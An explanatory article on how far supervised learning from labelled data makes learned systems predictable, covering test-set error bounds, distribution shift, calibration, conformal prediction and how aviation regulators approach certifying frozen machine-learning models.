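# Supervised Learning on Labelled Data: How Far It Makes Learned Systems Predictable

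## How labelled examples shape a learned system

Supervised learning is a way of building a computer program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. People collect inputs, such as photographs, recordings or patient records, and pair each with the output they consider correct. A training procedure then adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs come close to those answers, and developers use the adjusted function on new inputs that nobody has labelled. Engineers have built spam filters, speech recognisers, pedestrian detectors and programs that look for tumours in scans this way.

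Supervised learning is known as the predictable branch of machine learning. The correct answers are recorded, so anyone can count how often the program gets them wrong. When a deployed program makes a mistake, its developers can label more examples of that kind and retrain it. How well supervised learning deserves this reputation depends on what someone wants to predict and how the training procedure uses the labels.

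### From examples to a fitted function

An input reaches the program as numbers, such as the brightness of every dot in a photograph. A label is the output that a person, or a process people trust, marks as right for that input, and labelled data is a set of inputs paired with their labels. Labelling takes a lot of work. ImageNet, a collection that researchers began in 2006 to improve image recognition, held 3.2 million images labelled by more than 49,000 online workers. Labellers also make mistakes, and sometimes the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer, so *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats a label as a random draw whose odds depend on the input, whereas older theory assumed one fixed right answer for each input.

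A model is a function that maps inputs to outputs and has adjustable numbers inside it, which engineers call parameters. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a cat flap with a camera that opens only for cats. Suppose, for simplicity, that the camera reports a single number $x$, a score for how pointed the animal's ears are, and that the model has a single parameter $w$. It turns the score into a probability that the animal is a cat:

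$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}}$$

With $x = 2$ and $w = 0.5$, the model gives a probability of 0.73.

Training needs a measure, called the loss, of how bad the model's output is given the label. For sorting things into categories, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label. If the animal was a cat and the model gave that label a probability of 0.73, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the model had given it a probability of 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

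Gradient descent computes how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. In the example, the slope is −0.54, so increasing $w$ lowers the loss. A step of one tenth of the slope takes $w$ from 0.5 to 0.554, which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.75 and lowers the loss to 0.285. Real training does the same with thousands to billions of parameters, one small batch of examples at a time, until the loss stops falling by much.

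The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the same loop in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* and distinguishes between offline and online learning. In offline learning, developers freeze the model's parameters at the end of development, before it goes into use. In online learning, the parameters keep changing with data from operation. The cat flap uses offline learning, since the maker trains the model once and it then runs unchanged in the customer's home.

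In supervised learning, a person or trusted process supplies the wanted output for each training input. Two other kinds of training do not need these labels. In self-supervised learning, the procedure makes its own targets from the data, for example by hiding the next word of a sentence and scoring the model's guess. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error from rewards that reflect the effects of its actions, without being given the right action. Developers of language models commonly use all three. In the supervised stage, called supervised fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on prompts paired with example answers.

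### What the training objective covers

Across a whole training set, the quantity that gradient descent lowers is an average. For $n$ labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$ and a model $f$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Developers care about the true risk, which is the expected loss over the entire population that the examples came from. Dive into Deep Learning says that developers minimise the empirical risk "with the hope to approximate minimizing the risk", because they can almost never collect data on the entire population.

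Only the $n$ sampled inputs appear in the sum, so two models that give the same outputs on those inputs have the same empirical risk, whatever they do elsewhere. For example, if the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the labels 0, 1 and 2, the rule $f(x) = x$ fits them perfectly. So does $g(x) = x + x(x-1)(x-2)$, because the added term is zero at all three inputs. Both rules have zero training loss, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. The rules are fairly close at an input of 1.5, where they give 1.5 and 1.125, but at an input of 10 they give 10 and 730.

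Training still produces some output at 10, which depends on the form of the function, the starting values of the parameters, the details of the procedure, and any patterns that happened to run through the sample. In one case from the textbook, developers trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine, where all the roadside had the same simple texture. The detector relied on that texture and failed in a real car.

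### The test set and the operating domain

A system can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so developers keep some labelled examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and use them only to measure error. If the cat flap misjudges 40 of 1,000 held-out photographs, its estimated error rate is 4%, and developers can calculate the margin of error from the size of the test set. They often hold out another portion, the validation set, for choosing settings such as the step size.

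The estimate carries over to actual use only if the training examples, the test examples and the cases in use all come independently from the same source. "Independently" means that one example gives no information about which example comes next. A thousand video frames of one cat, split at random between training and test, break that condition because every test frame is nearly identical to a frame in the training set. "The same source" means that each kind of case is as likely to appear in the collected data as in use. EASA includes this condition in its definition of generalisation, which is the ability to perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. Practitioners call such data in-distribution and data from any other source out-of-distribution. EASA warns that data from a different time, and possibly from different conditions, is likely to be out-of-distribution.

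A high score on a test set from the wrong source can be misleading. The textbook gives a first-hand account of a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. It would also have scored well on held-out samples from the same collection, but that score would have been little evidence that it could detect the disease in older men.

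One response is to define an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system should work. For a learned component, EASA requires developers to state the range and distribution of each operating parameter and the dependencies between parameters. The agency gives the example of a tool that calculates the spacing between aircraft on their final approach. The developers lacked the data to prove the learned model safe for every combination of inputs, so they measured its errors separately by wind, runway, aircraft type, airline and similar factors, on data kept apart from the training data. The tool uses the learned model where the error rate meets the target with enough confidence. Elsewhere it uses a conservative calculation without machine learning.

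Industries describe these domains differently. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) contrast self-driving cars, where developers build the domain from driving scenarios, with their proposal for aircraft, which starts from the parameters of the data. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) still considers it an open question how to derive a component's domain from the purpose of the whole system, and proposes a multi-step procedure for doing so.

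A description of the domain can also leave out a parameter that matters. EASA calls an input a "novelty" if it falls inside every stated range but would have fallen outside the domain if the developers had included one more parameter. If the maker of the cat flap specified only light level and distance from the camera, a fox one metre away at noon is inside the stated domain.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

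People who call a supervised system predictable may have any of four things in mind:

- Repeatability: the same input gives the same output.
- A known error rate: someone can say in advance how often the system will be wrong on average.
- Known failures: someone can say in advance which cases the system will get wrong.
- Known behaviour beyond the sample: someone can say in advance how the system will respond to kinds of input that nobody sampled.

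Repeatability comes mostly from freezing the model. A cat flap with a frozen model applies one fixed function, so the same photograph gets the same answer each time, apart from small numerical differences between computers and any randomness the developers add on purpose. EASA calls this property determinism and defines predictability separately, as the degree to which someone can make a correct quantitative forecast of a system's state. The separation is sensible because a frozen model can repeat an error that was hard to foresee. If the model mistakes a certain grey terrier for a cat, the flap will let the dog in every evening, and the flap's owner may have had no way to know this before the first visit.

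Knowing a system's error rate is not enough to predict which tasks it will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with several steps. For example, one agent might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both succeed in half of their attempts, but a user can learn which tasks the first agent fails and avoid giving it those. To distinguish such agents, the paper measures consistency by running each task repeatedly, taking the success rate $\hat{p}$ for that task, and averaging $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$ over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

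The usual tool for identifying a model's failures is its own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues require this confidence to be calibrated, so that cases with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time, and to discriminate, so that successes get higher confidence than failures. A model that is right in 95% of cases and assigns 95% confidence to every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the other 5%. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the researchers found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They tested agents built on language models, so the figures do not transfer to a frozen image classifier, but the distinctions still apply.

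Knowing how a system behaves beyond the sample is the most demanding of the four, and neither the training loss nor a held-out test set measures it. Testers can learn part of it by deliberately altering inputs, for instance by rewording an instruction or renaming a database field, but this only covers the alterations they think of.

### When the source changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. The joint probability of input $x$ and label $y$ factors as either $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. The table takes its definitions from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which uses the name "prior probability shift" for label shift, and its examples from the textbook.

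| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, $p(x)$ | The right answer for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$ | Training on photographs of cats and dogs, use on cartoons |
| Label shift | How common each label is, $p(y)$ | What the cases with each label look like, $p(x \mid y)$ | A disease becomes rarer while its symptoms stay the same |
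| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$ | The mix of inputs, $p(x)$ | Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis |

Under covariate shift, developers can sometimes compensate by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the cases in use. The right weight for an example is the probability of its input in use divided by the probability of that input in training. Developers can estimate this ratio without new labels by training a second classifier to tell the two collections of inputs apart. The method fails when an input occurs in use but had no chance of appearing in training, because the weight would be infinite. The blood-test company had roughly this problem, since its training data contained no healthy older men to give more weight to.

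Label shift can be easy to miss because the detector behaves as before. Suppose a test for a disease raises an alarm for 95% of people who are ill (its sensitivity) and no alarm for 95% of people who are well (its specificity). The developers evaluate it on 10,000 people, half of them ill. It raises 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are right. A clinic then screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill. The test raises 95 correct alarms among the 100 ill people and 495 false ones among the 9,900 healthy people, so about 16% of its 590 alarms are right.

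Overall accuracy is 95% in both groups, so checking only the average error rate would show no change, but a doctor who trusted each alarm as before would be wrong about five times in six. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists the general consequence that, under label shift, the probability of a label given the input changes even though the mix of cases within each label stays the same.

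The clinic can discover the problem without labelling any new cases. Alarms make up 5.9% of its results. If a share $\pi$ of the people are ill, the expected share of alarms is $0.95\pi + 0.05(1 - \pi)$, which equals 0.059 when $\pi$ is 0.01. Dive into Deep Learning gives the same calculation for any number of categories. The calculation requires a reasonably accurate classifier, no new categories and, above all, no change other than label shift.

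This repair does not work for concept shift. In the textbook's extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the animals stay the same, so monitoring only the unlabelled inputs will miss the change. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Theorists can still bound the error after a shift by the error before it plus a measure of the shift, if they can measure the shift.

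Using a model can itself cause a shift. In the textbook's example, a lender's model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and trainers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants learn to wear Oxfords, which changes both the mix of inputs and the relation between shoes and repayment.

When developers can get new labels, they commonly repair a deployed system by corrective retraining. They collect cases in which it failed, label them correctly and train on them. They may start from scratch with the enlarged training set. For tasks that change slowly, the textbook recommends keeping the existing parameters and taking a few more steps of gradient descent on the new data. For the cat flap, the average loss that training lowers would now include the loss on photographs of the fox, labelled "not a cat". The same parameters also produce the outputs for every other animal, so steps that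 lower the loss on foxes can also change the outputs for cats. The retrained model is a different function from the one the developers tested, so they need to measure its error rate again.

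## The case that a labelled test set makes error rates known in advance

Testers can estimate how often a frozen model will be wrong without understanding how it arrives at its outputs. Similarly, a polling company can estimate how millions of people will vote from a few thousand answers, without a theory of how people decide. On this statistical view, supervised learning deserves its reputation for predictability because labelled cases kept out of training let testers know the error rate before release.

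### The guarantee for a frozen model

Suppose testers run a frozen model on $n$ held-out cases and record a 1 for each wrong output and a 0 for each right one. The measured error rate $\hat{r}$ is the share of ones. The true error rate $r$ is the probability that a new case from the same source produces a 1. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the probability that the two rates are far apart:

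$$P\big(|\hat{r} - r| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin at 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test cases, the margin is the square root of 3.69/20,000, or 0.0136. At least 95% of test sets of this size would therefore give a measured error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one.

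Neither formula includes a term that describes the model. Once developers freeze the model, it gets each possible case either right or wrong, and the test set is a random sample of those cases. The margin is therefore the same for a model with one parameter as for a network with a billion. The guarantee requires only that the test cases are independent, that they come from the same source as the cases in use, and that nobody chose the model by looking at them. It covers how often the model disagrees with the labels, so errors in the labels distort the result.

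The margin is also conservative, because it has to hold for every possible error rate. If the measured rate is 4%, the usual calculation for proportions gives a margin of about 0.4 points with the same 10,000 cases. Greater precision requires many more cases, however, and Hoeffding's formula calls for about 18,400 for a margin of one point and 1.84 million for a tenth of a point.

An error rate can be known in advance and still be high. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a contest in which hundreds of researchers submitted thousands of models to predict how people's lives would turn out several years later. Even the winning model barely beat a simple baseline. This counts as a success on the statistical view, because the organisers learned from held-out data how little the models could predict.

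### Reusing a test set

Developers usually compare many models on one test set. If they fix all $T$ models before looking at any result, the chance that at least one estimate is badly off is at most the sum of the separate chances. For a margin $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the required number of test cases is then

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating the error rates of a thousand models to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 53,000 test cases, less than three times as many as for one model. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the formula for this number and explains that it fails once developers use one model's result to design the next, because later models then depend on the test set.

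As an extreme example, suppose the labels are coin flips, so that every model has a true accuracy of 50%. A developer tries 1,000 random guessers on 10,000 test cases, and by luck some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer reverses the answers of the low scorers and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined model will be right on about 60% of the test cases but only 50% of new ones.

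In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) put the possible bias from such a strategy on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ models are tested on $n$ examples, compared with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for models chosen independently of the test data. By the time $k$ approaches $n$, the worst-case guarantee no longer gives a useful bound on the error rate.

Collecting a new test set for each of a thousand rounds would take about 53 million labelled cases at the margin above. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a method called Thresholdout that needs fewer labelled cases. It compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the held-out data, and reveals the held-out result, with random noise added, only when the two differ noticeably. The developer therefore learns too little about individual test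 cases to tune the model to their quirks. In the paper's experiment, an analyst who used an ordinary held-out set both to pick attributes and to score the finished classifier got an inflated score, and Thresholdout prevented this.

Most developers still use the ordinary method, and the worst case rarely seems to happen. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images, yet the best models still did well on newly collected images from the same source. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where competitors checked their progress repeatedly against one held-out set and the organisers decided the final ranking on another set, used only once. It compared the two rankings and found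 little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Mania and colleagues attribute part of this to the models' similarity. Across 66 ImageNet models, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Similar models give developers fewer separate chances to score well by luck. Even without this effect, they calculated that 50,000 images are enough to measure the error rates of 257,397 models to within one percentage point, provided nobody chose the models by looking at the results.

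*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes a further criticism that these findings do not address, which is that researchers may come to build models that exploit artefacts in the data. An artefact found throughout a collection will also be in a fresh test set from that collection, so a model can rely on it without showing any sign of overfitting. Language models raise a more basic problem, because training text from the web may already contain the test questions, in which case the questions are not held out.

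### Bounds from the training data alone

A bound that needed no held-out cases would let developers train on every label they have, and it might also explain why a model works on new data. Such a bound is much harder to get, because training searches through a huge number of functions and picks one for its low error on the training examples. Classical theory deals with this by bounding the gap between training error and true error simultaneously for every function the model can represent. The bound depends on how rich that set of functions is.

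The best-known measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs for which the model can produce every possible assignment of two labels. For example, the rule "call it a cat if the ear score is above $t$", with $t$ adjustable, can give a single animal either label. But with two animals, it can never call the lower-scoring one a cat and the higher-scoring one not, so its VC dimension is 1. For a model with VC dimension $d$ and $n$ training examples, the gap is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. If $d$ is as large as $n$, the bound is vacuous, meaning it is no better than what anyone could have said without data.

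Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether deep networks can fit labels that have no relation to the images. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one, then trained the same networks with the same settings. With the true labels, a network of about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random labels, it again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. Training on random labels took only modestly longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

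A classical bound that depends only on the network, the number of examples and the training settings has the same value for both CIFAR10 runs. To be valid for the random labels, it has to allow a gap of about 90 points, which makes it useless for the true labels, where the gap was about 14 points. Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to the VC dimension and to two alternatives, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability. Rademacher complexity measures how well a model can match random labels, and uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example changes the trained model.

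*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the random-label results count against one possible defence of the classical account, that the networks are effectively simple despite their many parameters. On its reasoning, a simple collection of functions would have failed to fit random labels and so shown a high training error. Common restraints on training do not explain why the network generalises either. Zhang and colleagues found that random cropping of the images and a penalty on large parameters raised test accuracy with the true labels to 89.05%, but the network generalised fairly well without them. In both runs, accuracy on the held-out images correctly showed how well the network had generalised, which is a strong argument for relying on test sets.

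PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1999, are the main route by which theorists have recovered useful results. Before seeing the data, they choose a probability distribution $P$ over parameter settings, called the prior. Training then leads to another distribution $Q$, the posterior. In a common version of the bound, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where both errors are averages over models drawn from $Q$:

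$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. The bound therefore depends on how far training moved from the prior, which may be only a little even for a network with many parameters. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a KL term of 5,000 adds 22 percentage points to the training error, and a term of 50,000 adds 71.

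*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the progress since then. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a three-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their bound applied to a network with randomly drawn parameters, whereas a product would normally use one fixed set. Later researchers obtained bounds for convolutional networks with up to 20 layers and for the language model LLaMA2. The LLaMA2 bound applies to a version compressed to 2 bits per parameter and may not hold for the original model.

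Bounds for language models remain loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits on the average loss of GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019, when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The measured loss was 7.37 bits, and random guessing gives 15.62. Guessing is equivalent to choosing among about 50,000 equally likely tokens, the bound to choosing among about 29,000, and the measured loss to choosing among about 165. With 32,000 samples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing. The larger Gemma-2B did somewhat better, with a bound of 13.60 bits, a measured loss of 6.43 and 17.97 for guessing.

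Developers also adapt language models by searching for a better prompt without changing the model. If a prompt has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are $50{,}000^{20}$ possibilities. With that many possibilities and 100 labelled examples, the formula for $T$ models gives a margin of 105 points, which is too wide to rule out any error rate. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tightens such bounds with more informative priors, which give some prompts more weight than others before the search starts. Even so, a separate test set of 100 examples would give a margin of 14 points for the finished prompt, whatever its length.

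### Rare harms

A margin of one point is little use for a failure that should happen less than once in a million cases. For such failures, testers often see none at all and want to know what they can conclude. If the failure rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

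For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p$ is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. To support a claim of less than one in a million, they need three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one fails.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher takes 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the car's rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Detecting a 20% improvement on human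 drivers, with an 80% chance of success, takes 11 billion miles. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

More frequent harms are easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough. The same fleet could drive either distance in two months or less. In principle, though, developers have to restart the count whenever they retrain the model.

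*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates assume a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. The figure of 8.8 billion miles is also fairly reliable, since a fleet would have about 96 fatalities over that distance. The objection matters for cars much safer than human drivers. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's Gaussian formula gives 78 million miles, which cannot be right because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

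Stricter targets require even more testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which life-critical systems such as aircraft controls may have to meet. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

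Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could shorten the wait by repairing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Both calculations concern handwritten software, but the argument about testing time treats the program as a black box, so it also applies to a learned model. Hoeffding's bound is so general because it doesn't depend on what is inside the model, but for the same reason testers can't use what they know about the inside to tighten it.

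Some systems can run through test cases much faster than they would in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.32 years of testing. Someone still has to establish the right answer for every case, which for a supervised model means millions of labels. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic and shows at least one meaningful case where reliability can be measured, but he does not expect measurement to be practical everywhere.

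### Calibrated confidence

An overall error rate is the same for every case, but a user has to decide about one case at a time. Testers can apply the same statistical approach to the model's stated confidence by measuring calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are right.

Developers check this by grouping held-out cases by confidence. Suppose the cat flap's model gives 600 of 1,000 photographs a confidence of 95% and gets 540 of them (90%) right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 70% and gets 280 (70%) right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of cases, so here it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0, or 3 percentage points.

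If a model is overconfident, developers can often correct it with a few labelled cases and no retraining. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's score by a constant $T$ before converting it to a probability. Without scaling, a score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95; with $T = 2$, it gives 0.82. Developers choose the $T$ that minimizes loss on held-out labelled cases. For a yes-or-no decision at 50%, scaling changes the model's confidence but not its answers.

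Calibration can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 1,000 photographs. It gets 855 of the 900 daylight photographs right but only 45 of the 100 taken at dusk. Because it is right on 900 overall, it appears perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong on most of the dusk photographs. Calibration also depends on where the cases come from, as with the disease test whose alarms became far less trustworthy in the clinic.

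### Conformal prediction

Calibration describes how well a model's confidence has matched the results so far. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over several decades, turns any confidence score into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

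The version most suitable for a frozen model is split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Developers train and freeze the model, keeping 99 labelled cases out of training.
2. For each of these cases, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model found the right answer unlikely.
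3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, the position is $(n+1)$ times the target, rounded up.
4. For a new input, the system outputs every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the system outputs the set of labels to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.3. For an animal that the model rates 55% cat, 35% fox and 10% dog, the set is "cat or fox". The cat flap could stay closed whenever the set contains anything besides "cat".

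The guarantee comes from ranking the new case's score among the 99 calibration scores. The new score is the one the case would have with its correct label, which nobody knows yet. If all 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to be in any position from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee is the same for good and poor models, but a poor model's sets have to be larger.

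The 90% is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases. With only 99 calibration cases, the coverage of any one threshold will usually be between about 84% and 95%. Coverage can also differ between kinds of cases. If a fifth of the photographs were taken at dusk, the sets could contain the right label for every daylight photograph and only half of the dusk ones, and overall coverage would still be 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts a proof that no method can guarantee the coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data. Developers can set a separate threshold for each group they know about, such as photographs taken at dusk, but they need enough labelled cases from each group.

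Exchangeability fails when the new cases come from a different source. For covariate shift, one extension weights the calibration scores the way developers reweight training examples, with the same limits. The threshold is then the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new case's weight.

Another extension adjusts the threshold during use and needs no description of the shift. The system raises the threshold by nine small steps each time the prediction set misses the correct label and lowers it by one step each time the set contains it. The threshold can stay within its limits only if about one case in ten is a miss, so coverage approaches 90% in the long run even if the source keeps changing. However, the system needs the correct label soon after each prediction, and it is less repeatable than a frozen model because its rule changes during use.

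Split conformal prediction works unchanged for a language model that answers multiple-choice questions, because the answer options serve as the labels. Free text has too many possible outputs to list, so developers can instead divide each answer into separate factual claims, give every claim a confidence score and delete those at or below a cut-off. For each of 99 calibration questions, people check the claims and find the cut-off just high enough to remove every false one. If developers then use the 90th smallest of these cut-offs, the shortened answer to a new question has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim. The system may have to delete most of the answer, and the 90% holds only while users ask the same mix of questions that the developers used for calibration.

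## Why aviation and medical regulators began with supervised, frozen models

An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that new software is safe before anyone flies with it. Engineers usually write down what the software must do, trace each line of code to one of those requirements, and test until they have run every part of the code. Training sets a neural network's parameters, so engineers have no such lines to trace. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a network, since every input exercises all its neurons to some degree.

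Regulators therefore needed a different kind of evidence. Aviation regulators began with models that developers train on labelled data and then freeze. Medical regulators also began with frozen models but have since set out how a maker may retrain one.

### The draft aviation standard

In 2019 two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, set up a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If regulators endorse it, companies will be able to get a learned component approved by following it, as they already do with a shared standard for conventional software.

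The committee described the seventh draft of the standard to the US Federal Aviation Administration in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue covers only supervised, non-adaptive models and limits how critical their function may be. Aviation engineers grade functions by the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft) through B (hazardous) and C (major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload) to D (minor) and E (no effect on safety). Developers still have to carry out a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B.

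The committee's reason for the ceiling is that machine learning is new and its uncertainties are hard to judge. The amount of testing needed also supports the ceiling. Regulators generally expect large aircraft to have a major failure less than once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a major failure and three billion without a catastrophic one.

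The committee justifies the restriction to supervised offline learning by saying that it "limits risk by preventing online learning" and limits the ways of integrating a model into a larger system. This is a good reason for freezing a model, but it does not explain why the training data should have labels, since developers can freeze a model after any kind of training. Bezzecchi and colleagues justify the same restriction in EASA's guidance differently, saying that industry uses supervised learning widely and understands it better than the alternatives.

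In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on ED-324 and hoped to publish it in June 2026. In October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and EUROCAE has scheduled a report for June 2027 on what the standard lacks for that purpose.

### What EASA and the FAA want to see

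EASA calls its approach "learning assurance". Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and works on new inputs. In a paper that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, the agency said the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on sampled data would generalise to unseen operational data.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, breaks this into objectives. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, developers should:

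- set requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the data, and check the data against them
- keep records that let an auditor trace each version of the model to its data and training run
- measure performance on independent data that reflect the conditions of use
- put numerical bounds on how well the model generalises
- test how the model responds to noise, small changes in the input and abnormal situations
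- show that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer does not make it worse.

An aircraft's computer is usually much less powerful than the machines used for training, so developers may store the parameters with fewer digits or simplify the network. Either change produces a slightly different function from the one they tested.

Providing bounds on generalisation is the hardest objective to meet, because bounds from training data alone are mostly too loose to be useful for deep networks. EASA included it while still looking for practical ways to meet it. Its MLEAP research project with Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied guarantees on data, generalisation and robustness. The partners tried methods on simple problems first, then on speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection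 of aircraft. According to EASA (2024), the two-year project assessed methods and tools and proposed a general development process. EASA planned to use the findings when writing its rules.

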